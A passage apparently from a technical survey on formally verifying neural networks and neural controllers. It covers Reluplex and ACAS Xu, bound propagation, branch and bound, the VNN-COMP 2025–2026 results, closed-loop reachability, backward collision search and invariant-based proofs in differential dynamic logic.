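For the query y > 1.5, no series of repairs can succeed, and Reluplex splits a neuron after five attempts to repair it. If the first neuron is active, x is at least 0, so the second neuron must be inactive and y is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, x is at most 0 and y is again at most 1. Splitting the first neuron therefore fixes the state of the second as well. Katz and colleagues found that the same effect made large networks manageable, since splitting about 10% of the neurons often fixed the state of all the others.

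### The ACAS Xu networks

The 300-neuron networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether the table would fit in the memory of certified aircraft computers. The 45 networks that could replace it take up less than 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, about 13,000 parameters and five outputs, one score per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers had handled only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer.

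Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In words, the third states that if another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards one's own, the network does not advise "clear of conflict", which means no turn. To write it in symbols, let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction to the other aircraft and ψ its heading relative to one's own, both in radians, and let v_own and v_int be the two speeds in feet per second. The property is:

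for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, at least one of the four turns has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours and with 52,080 splits. But the formal property covers much less than its description in words suggests. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in under a second and any turn would come too late. The proof is correct, but it shows almost nothing about whether the networks avoid collisions, and Bak and Tran later found collisions when they analysed whole encounters.

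Five more properties held on every network tested. Reluplex took more than four and a half days to prove another property, a limit on the "clear of conflict" score for distant, slow aircraft, on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. A related property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The eighth property also failed, on an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this fault. Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove the seventh property, whose input region covers every distance and angle and every speed within the networks' range.

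### Bounding the output

Most current verifiers start by computing limits on the output and split into cases only when these limits are too loose. The simplest way to compute the limits is to pass intervals through the network. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so z₁ and z₂ do too. After the ReLU step, a₁ and a₂ each lie in [0, 1], so their sum y lies in [0, 2]. This range is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5, because the calculation allows a₁ and a₂ to both be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

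Splitting the input region at x = 0 makes it possible to prove the property. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. The same bound holds for x between −1 and 0, where the first neuron outputs 0. So y stays below 1.5 over the whole region.

Linear relaxation avoids the split by keeping track of x. If z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so a ≤ (z + 1)/2. For the two neurons, this gives

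y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two occurrences of x cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1. Many tools do something similar with zonotopes, sets that record how each quantity depends on shared inputs. In the example, a zonotope gives exactly the range [0, 1].

The relaxation also needs a line below the graph, and a ≥ αz is valid for every slope α from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on y is −1. With equal slopes, x cancels again and the bound is 0, which is exact. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to this step.

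Even the best slopes may not be enough to prove a true bound. On the same interval, ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5, but the tightest upper bound from the relaxation is 0.75. Proving that the output is at most 0.6 therefore requires splitting the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is active, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5, and if it is inactive, the output is 0. In networks with many layers, such gaps accumulate.

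If only part of an over-approximate output set is forbidden, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the forbidden values. This happens, for example, when the set is [0, 2] and the limit is 1.5. Marzari and colleagues define a violation as the case where the whole set is forbidden, which, read literally, would count the inconclusive case as safe.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bounds with splits:

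1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole input region. If they exclude every forbidden output, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, for instance by following the gradient towards a forbidden output. If the search finds one, the property fails.
3. Otherwise, divide the problem in two and repeat these steps for each part. The property holds once every part has been proved.

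A verifier can divide either the input region or the states of a neuron. Dividing the region works well when the network has few inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives only 32 boxes, but doing the same to an image with 3,072 values would give more than 10^900. For images, tools usually split neurons into active and inactive cases instead. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to its method of building these conditions into the bounds without a separate linear programming solver. Graphics processors can compute bounds for many parts at once, and the eight highest-ranked tools in the 2026 competition all used them.

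Some tools also discard the parts of a region they have already proved safe. Suppose the limit in the example were 0.8. For x between 0 and 1, the verifier has proved that y is at most x, so it only needs to keep checking values of x above 0.8. The α,β-CROWN team describes a technique of this kind in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The technique cut running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

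Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the tool can keep splitting until every neuron has a fixed state. Whether a tool counts as complete can therefore depend on its settings. Marzari and colleagues list PyRAT, a French verifier, only as sound, while its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then computes relaxed bounds, but never splits. It proved 54 properties on the ACAS Xu benchmark, while the best tools proved 139. But it solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so some practical properties need no splitting.

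### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In the competition, an instance is one network with one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Of the 25 benchmarks, 16 were in the regular track and 9 were in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer than half the teams voted to include.

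The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came a close second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth, partly because NeuralSAT was penalized for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

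The ACAS Xu networks have become easy to verify. Within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, including those with the seventh property, which Reluplex had been unable to settle.

The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on selected benchmarks from 2026, in order of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
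|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
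| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not estimate how often verification succeeds in general, because many of the benchmarks are deliberately difficult. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, the designers removed instances that basic bound propagation could prove.

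### Why parameter count is a poor guide

α,β-CROWN had no difficulty with the largest network in the table but left 77 instances undecided on networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The smallest network, with 275 parameters, was one of the hardest for most tools, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

Verification difficulty depends more on how many neurons can be either active or inactive within the input region. If a neuron's input z stays between 1 and 3, the neuron is always active and needs no split. Replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) makes it harder to analyse, because the output still equals z but both ReLUs now change state inside the region. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks altered on this principle. They compute the same function as the originals, so any extra difficulty comes from how they represent it. α,β-CROWN solved all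 120 instances in the benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, while PyRAT solved 94.

A wider input region lets more neurons change state, which can make a proof take longer. Katz and colleagues measured this effect by proving that an ACAS Xu network gives the same advisory for all inputs close to a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each scaled input could vary by 0.01. It took 22 minutes at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1, more than 2,000 times as long as at 0.01. Proving that small changes have little effect around every possible input is harder. It requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

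The size of the region also explains much of the VGG-16 result. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's calculation hardly varies.

A network with few inputs is easier to verify because the verifier can divide the input region directly. The joined generator and controller from the runway study have 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 instances of the taxiing benchmark, though each instance covers only a small part of the range of positions and headings.

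The type of calculation also affects how hard a network is to verify. The traffic sign classifiers reduce many intermediate values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them. Transformers, which weigh parts of the input against one another, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so ReLU cases alone cannot describe them. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with known counterexamples, so the benchmark could easily miss a false proof, and because ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere.

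### Learned planners are a harder target

Whether a learned planner can be verified depends on its architecture as well as its parameter count. MAPF-GPT-85M, a transformer policy for multi-agent path finding, has 85 million parameters. That is fewer than VGG-16, but the two networks in the vision transformer benchmark are more than 1,000 times smaller than MAPF-GPT-85M. Their designers had already reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard operation to make them easier to verify. Size was also one reason Nath and colleagues left their diffusion and vision-language planners unverified.

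Planning properties also tend to cover large regions of the input space. "Never go forward when the front reading is at most 1 metre" has to hold for every combination of the other readings, which is much broader than proving that a classifier gives the same answer for slightly altered versions of one photograph. The benchmarks closest to planning, with properties over wide ranges of states, mostly use small networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu has 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and a benchmark of safety certificates for control tasks has at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs. The lattice networks are much larger, with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and a special structure in which many weights are zero.

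Anyone who wants to prove a wide-ranging property of a policy therefore has good reason to keep the network small and give it a few meaningful inputs, such as distances and angles. The drone controller shows that a low parameter count does not guarantee a proof will succeed, so it is worth running a verifier on early versions before settling on a design.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Certified training includes a network's bounds in the training loss, whereas ordinary training rewards only correct answers. For each training example, it computes bounds on the network's output over a small region around the input, for instance with intervals, and penalises the worst output that the bounds allow. The network then learns weights for which simple bounds are tight. Adversarial training instead penalises errors on the worst inputs that a search can find, which can make a network more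 robust but does not directly tighten its bounds.

The two-neuron example also shows how training for tighter bounds can reduce accuracy. If training multiplied the output by 0.7, intervals alone would give an upper bound of 1.4, which would prove the limit of 1.5 without a split. But at x = 1 the network would output 0.7 instead of 1. Real training can change the network in more ways than scaling its output, but there is still a tradeoff between accuracy and tight bounds.

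One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers with certified training. Ladner and colleagues give results for 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each proof. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The table covers the four networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The permitted change applies to every pixel value and is measured on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

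| Permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 levels | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Fewer proofs ran out of time with 8 levels than with 2, even though the region is four times as wide in every direction. A likely reason is that training for the larger change put much more emphasis on tight bounds, which would also help explain the lower accuracy. Counterexamples are also more common in a larger region, and the verifier can often find them quickly.

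At 2 levels, the verifier left too many images undecided to show whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but also more than twice as many undecided images. If all of those were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 proof attempts ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing.

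For a planner, the drop in accuracy could mean longer routes or more frequent stops. The results of certified training also depend on the regions used in training. A policy trained to have tight bounds for small sensor errors may still have loose bounds over the much larger region covered by a rule such as "never go forward when something is within a metre". The training regions should therefore resemble the region covered by the property that the verifier will have to prove.

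## Proving that a neural controller avoids collision over a fixed time

Reachability analysis extends bounds on a single network output to a whole run of the system:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound every output the network can produce for states in that set, using the methods for verifying a network on its own.
3. Combine the states and outputs with the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.
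4. Check that this set does not overlap the unsafe set, then return to step 2 with the new set. Stop at the time horizon.

If none of the reachable sets overlaps the unsafe set, the system cannot collide at any of the checked times. For continuous motion, the tool must also enclose the states between decisions. The proof holds only up to the time horizon. Proving safety for unlimited time requires an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves.

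According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing exact reachable sets is generally intractable for nonlinear motion and neural controllers. Tools therefore compute over-approximations, which may include states the system cannot reach, so an overlap with the unsafe set does not show whether a collision can occur.

### Why the sets grow

Suppose x is a robot's sideways distance from the centre of a corridor. The controller outputs u = −0.5x, the next position is x' = x + u, and the robot starts with x between −1 and 1. Each step halves the distance, so after ten steps the robot is within about 0.001 of the centre.

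A tool that treats x and u as independent ranges computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this to the range of x, and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for x'. To reach 1.5, the robot would need x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x is −1. This error multiplies the range by 1.5 at every step, so if the walls are at −2 and 2, the proof fails at the second step.

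| Step | True largest distance | Treating x and u as independent | Tracking the dependence, with an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.021 |

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, explain that this approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. The calculation allows for any behaviour that keeps the controller's outputs within the range, including always steering towards the nearer wall. *POLAR-Express* (2023) gives the same reason why simply joining a network verifier to a tool for equations of motion produces poor results.

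Keeping u as a function of x avoids this problem. Substituting u = −0.5x gives exactly x' = 0.5x. For a real network, linear relaxation can bound u between two lines, for example −0.5x − 0.01 and −0.5x + 0.01. Then x' is within 0.01 of 0.5x. Each step halves the existing error and adds at most 0.01, so the total error never exceeds 0.02.

Splitting the start set into pieces also helps, but it takes a lot of computation. With independent ranges, each piece still widens by a factor of 1.5 per step, although its centre moves towards 0. Keeping every piece narrower than 0.1 after ten steps would require more than 1,100 pieces, or more than a trillion with four variables of this kind.

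The computed set can also grow too large if the tool ignores dependence between state variables. Suppose the motion rotates a square set of positions by 45 degrees per step, and the tool draws a new upright box around the result each time. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Many tools therefore use zonotopes, which can tilt with the set, or Taylor models, which describe each state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error.

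Faster controllers usually steer better, but they are harder to verify because each decision adds error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes this tradeoff for the taxiing aircraft. The controller in the earlier proof acted once per second, while this paper analyses a version that steers continuously. In each small cell of positions and headings, it replaces the network with a linear formula and an error bound, which an ordinary tool for differential equations can handle.

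### The 2026 comparison of closed-loop verifiers

Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks in the 2026 round of the annual comparison that Sasaki and colleagues describe. Some benchmarks have several controllers or start sets, so one benchmark can include several instances. CORA reported results for 23 instances, proving 14, refuting seven and leaving two undecided. CROWN-Reach proved 14 of 22 and JuliaReach 11 of 17, while immrax reported only six results. The table gives times for some tasks, with a dash where a tool reported no result.

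| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor altitude | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | – | Undecided |
| Navigation, standard controller | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |

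Car following is the cruise control task in which the car in front brakes suddenly. All four tools proved that the gap between the cars stays large enough throughout a 5-second period. The initial gap varies by 21 metres, but each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second.

Many of the other start sets are tiny. In one task, a wheeled vehicle starts about 10 units from its goal, in a square 0.05 units wide, with a heading known to within about 0.6 degrees. The quadrotor's start set is wider, at 0.8 units for each of its three position and three velocity variables. CROWN-Reach had to split it into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a start set 100 times narrower in each of those variables. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only after shrinking every range in the start set to 40% of its original width. The networks are small too, with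 at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

The verdict can also depend on how a tool treats time. In a single-pendulum task, the controller is supposed to act every 0.05 seconds and hold its output in between. Three tools proved the property with this timing. immrax treats the controller as acting continuously and found a violation. A proof therefore needs to use the same timing as the deployed controller. Individual verdicts are also worth checking against the text, since the results table lists immrax as refuting an attitude control property that, according to the text, it verified.

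### VerticalCAS, docking and navigation

VerticalCAS is an open-source imitation of an early aircraft collision avoidance system that gives vertical advisories. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced it and a horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS, because some of the real systems were not publicly available. VerticalCAS consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and issues a new advisory every second.

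In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft descends towards another in level flight 129 to 133 feet below it. The two must remain more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. The property covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to the advice, but the tools checked a simpler version in which the pilot always chooses either the middle of the permitted range or the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

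| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agreed on the four with middle acceleration. At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks pass or fail depending on how hard the pilot pulls up. Even a proof for the worst acceleration does not cover every pilot, because a different response leads to a different state, where the networks may give different advice.

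The refutations at the two highest speeds reveal little about the networks, because no advice could have satisfied the property. The strongest acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity. At 28.5 feet per second, a pilot who starts 133 feet above the other aircraft and immediately pulls up this hard is still only 97 feet above it after two seconds. The same is true at 25.5 feet per second, starting 129 feet above the other aircraft: the property cannot be satisfied. The violations are also not collisions, because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and the property covers only the first ten seconds.

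In the docking task, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance between them shrinks. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. At the closest corner of the start set, the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so an over-approximation that overstates the speed there by 2% fails immediately. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities in both directions.

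In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and then be in a goal region. The task has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard controller learned from individual states, while the robust one learned from whole sets of states, an approach similar to certified training. CORA ran about 180 times faster on the robust controller than on the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the start set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. Such training can help more in a closed loop than for a single output, because looser bounds at one step enlarge the set of states that enters the next.

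Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, try to reduce the need for splitting by tracking dependence over several steps. By default, their tool CLIPPER passes boxes from one step to the next. If the check fails at some step, CLIPPER bounds the states there directly in terms of the starting state and any disturbances, which keeps the dependence that the boxes lose. It can also split the set of states mid-run. In two tests with 96 pieces, splitting mid-run made the volume of the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start set.

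Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 comparison, converted to discrete time steps. It proved six of the eight properties that hold. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on car following, compared with 60 for CORA. It was slower than CORA on the wheeled vehicle (79 seconds versus 13), probably because its boxes fit rotating sets poorly. No tool that could run the docking and quadrotor instances could prove or disprove their properties.

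### Searching backwards from a collision

A proof for ACAS Xu must cover a large set of starting states. Encounters can begin at any bearing, with the controlled aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Bak and Tran therefore started from the possible collisions and worked backwards to find encounters that could lead to them.

Backward analysis can also succeed where forward analysis fails. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes cases in which runs from the same start set diverge. If some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single box around both groups includes the obstacle. A backward search instead checks whether any starting state leads to the obstacle.

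A network's output does not determine its input, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Bak and Tran avoided having to invert the networks by rounding the aircraft's state before it reaches them. They initially rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Each network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run it on every relevant one. This works for networks of any size or type.

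Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, the last advisory, and whether their vertical separation was changing. From each set, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Assume that the last advisory was, say, a strong right turn. Calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Each advisory fixes the turn rate at 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, so this is a linear calculation.
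2. List the rounded states in this earlier set and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which a network does advise a strong right turn.
3. If no states remain, this branch of the search is safe. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in a remaining state, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. Otherwise, go back another second.

If every branch ends with no states left, the rounded system is safe. A collision found by the search may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft missed each other, they halved one of the rounding steps and searched again. They proved that repeated refinement leads either to a safety proof for the rounded system or to a collision in the original one, with one theoretical exception: a backward path that continues forever without reaching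 a valid start. They never encountered such a path.

### The collisions and why earlier proofs missed them

The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. The table lists four of the encounters. As before, passing within 500 feet at the same altitude counts as a collision.

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Length | What goes wrong |
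|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The aircraft starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path and turns back into it |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | The system keeps advising right turns in the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advice switches from a weak left to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

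The encounter in which the aircraft turns back is the most worrying, because there would have been no collision without the system. Developers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of collisions in simulations. A system can reduce that total and still cause some collisions.

In the 159-second encounter, the advice changes as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. The input for the intruder's bearing then jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

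None of the collisions contradicts the open-loop properties that Katz and colleagues proved for these networks. In the 58-second encounter, the system advises a turn every second once the intruder is in range, which satisfies the requirement to turn when another aircraft approaches. Whether the turn is enough to prevent a collision depends on the speeds, the turn rate and the time available. In the 61-second encounter, the system advises 47 weak right turns in a row. Each changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees, but together they bring the aircraft back into danger.

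Random simulation also missed many dangerous cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, which averaged 17 collisions per batch. When the altitude difference was changing, the average fell to 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. No aircraft that collided in those simulations was flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

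Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran also analyzed fast aircraft alone and, with finer rounding, proved the rounded system safe for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It does not cover the original networks, which can give different advice between the rounded points. But if an aircraft's software rounded its inputs in the same way, the proof would apply to that software under the same assumptions about sensors, pilots and motion.

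### Later work on aircraft networks

Rounding makes a network behave like a large lookup table, which Bak and Tran suggest could make certification easier. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) take a related approach for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They run the network on every point of the grid that defines the original table, and store the table's advice wherever the network's differs. In their best designs, the network matches the table on at least 97% of the points, so they store little advice. The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, but this does not prove that the table itself prevents collisions.

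Forward analysis of ACAS Xu has covered much narrower conditions. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues examined two encounters with fixed speeds, in which the aircraft using ACAS Xu starts somewhere on a line 2,000 feet long. They judged one encounter safe. In the other, about half the computed sets crossed the intruder's path. They used simulations to estimate how far nearby trajectories can spread apart. This estimate has only a probabilistic guarantee, so the safe result is weaker than a worst-case proof.

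*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyses VerticalCAS over a far wider range than the benchmark's 4 feet of starting altitude. It covers intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, and uses an invariant to cover unlimited time. Its networks have 270 neurons each and are larger than those in the benchmark. Two of the eight networks were safe and six were not. In one example, the system advises a climb and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near collision 6 seconds later. The analysis left out "clear of conflict" advice, so the safe verdicts do not cover it.

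*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward searches for nonlinear systems and reports better performance than earlier reachability methods. A forward search has few states to follow when the start set is small, but when the start set covers a whole operating range, as in ACAS Xu, searching backward from the collisions can leave far fewer cases to check. An earlier forward analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 processor-hours. At the same aircraft speeds, Bak and Tran's backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute.

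## Proving safety for unlimited time with invariants and barrier functions

A reachability proof stops at its time horizon, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. This calls for an invariant, a set of states that must meet three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. If the system is in the set when the controller makes a decision, it stays in the set at least until the next decision.

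The third condition covers only one control period. But the system is still in the set when that period ends, so the same argument applies to the next period and every one after it. The proof doesn't require computing where the system might be after 10 or 10,000 steps, so approximation errors don't build up.

### When a robot may accelerate

Suppose a robot is a distance d from a wall and drives towards it at speed v. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 2, and its controller decides at least once every 0.1 seconds. Touching the wall at zero speed does not count as a collision.

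From 10 metres per second, the robot needs 2 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 5 metres per second, so it travels 10 metres. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2 · 5), or v²/10. A candidate invariant is therefore d ≥ v²/10, which contains every state from which the robot can still stop. It meets the first condition if the robot starts far enough from the wall, and the second because v²/10 is never negative.

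The third condition depends on what the controller may do. A controller that accelerates whenever d is at least v²/10 is unsafe. If the robot is 10.5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, this controller accelerates, and 0.1 seconds later the robot is 9.49 metres away and moving at 10.2 metres per second. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 3 metres per second.

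The rule for accelerating must therefore include the distance the robot covers before it can change its mind:

- In 0.1 seconds of acceleration, it travels 10 · 0.1 + ½ · 2 · 0.1² = 1.01 metres.
- It is then moving at 10.2 metres per second and needs 10.2²/10 = 10.404 metres to stop.

The total is 11.414 metres, so the robot may accelerate only if it has at least that much room. Coasting at constant speed requires 1 + 10 = 11 metres, and with less than that the robot must brake.

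The margin m = d − v²/10 shows why this works at every speed. Full braking leaves m unchanged, because each metre the robot travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared reduces m by 1.4 metres per metre travelled, 1 because the wall is closer and 0.4 because the stopping distance is longer. Over 0.1 seconds the robot travels 0.1v + 0.01 metres, so it may accelerate only if m is at least 1.4 · (0.1v + 0.01). The margin then never becomes negative, even between decisions. The proof assumes exact measurements, brakes that always deliver 5 metres per second squared, and a controller that is never late.

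### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. Its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks proofs in it. With braking b, maximum acceleration A and control period T, the claim about the robot is:

d ≥ v²/(2b) → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

"Control" chooses either full braking or any acceleration that passes the distance test. "Motion" follows the differential equations d′ = −v and v′ = a for any time up to T, and the robot stays put once it has stopped. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that whatever follows them is true after every possible run. To prove such a formula, the user supplies an invariant, and the prover's loop rule reduces the proof to the three conditions above.

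Because b, A and T are symbols, one proof covers every robot of this kind, with strong or weak brakes. It also covers every controller that obeys the rule, because "control" describes everything a controller may do. Such a description is called a control envelope. The remaining task is to show that a particular network stays within the envelope.

### From the envelope to a query about a network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* introduced a method for this step, called VerSAILLE. It first derives from the envelope a formula that tells whether the envelope permits a given action in a given state. It then has a verifier search for a state that is in the invariant and in which the network chooses a forbidden action. For the braking robot, this means a state where

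d ≥ v²/10, d < v²/10 + 1.4 · (0.1v + 0.01), and the network chooses "accelerate at 2".

A similar query covers coasting. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, a theorem in the paper extends the envelope's safety proof to the network for unlimited time. The query is open-loop, so the verifier doesn't need the equations of motion, which the KeYmaera X proof already covers. After retraining, engineers only have to rerun the query. The query must cover only states inside the invariant, because outside it even full braking cannot prevent a crash.

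Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints, and this query contains v². N3V, a tool built to handle such queries, encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear queries to a standard verifier. A counterexample to a linear query may exist only because of the approximation. But around any counterexample there is a region in which a ReLU network reduces to a single linear function, so an exact solver can check the original condition there with only the network's inputs as unknowns. This makes N3V complete as well as sound for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions. N3V also groups cases that share the same inputs, which for one aircraft network reduced as many as 39 trillion combinations of constraints to 19,000 queries.

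### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

The first case study is a cruise control that follows a car driving at constant speed. A network with four layers of 64 neurons produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. Further training started about 13% of the runs in the regions where the network had failed. After two rounds, N3V proved the network safe in 124 seconds, except in a small region at distances below 0.08, where a conventional emergency brake has to take over.

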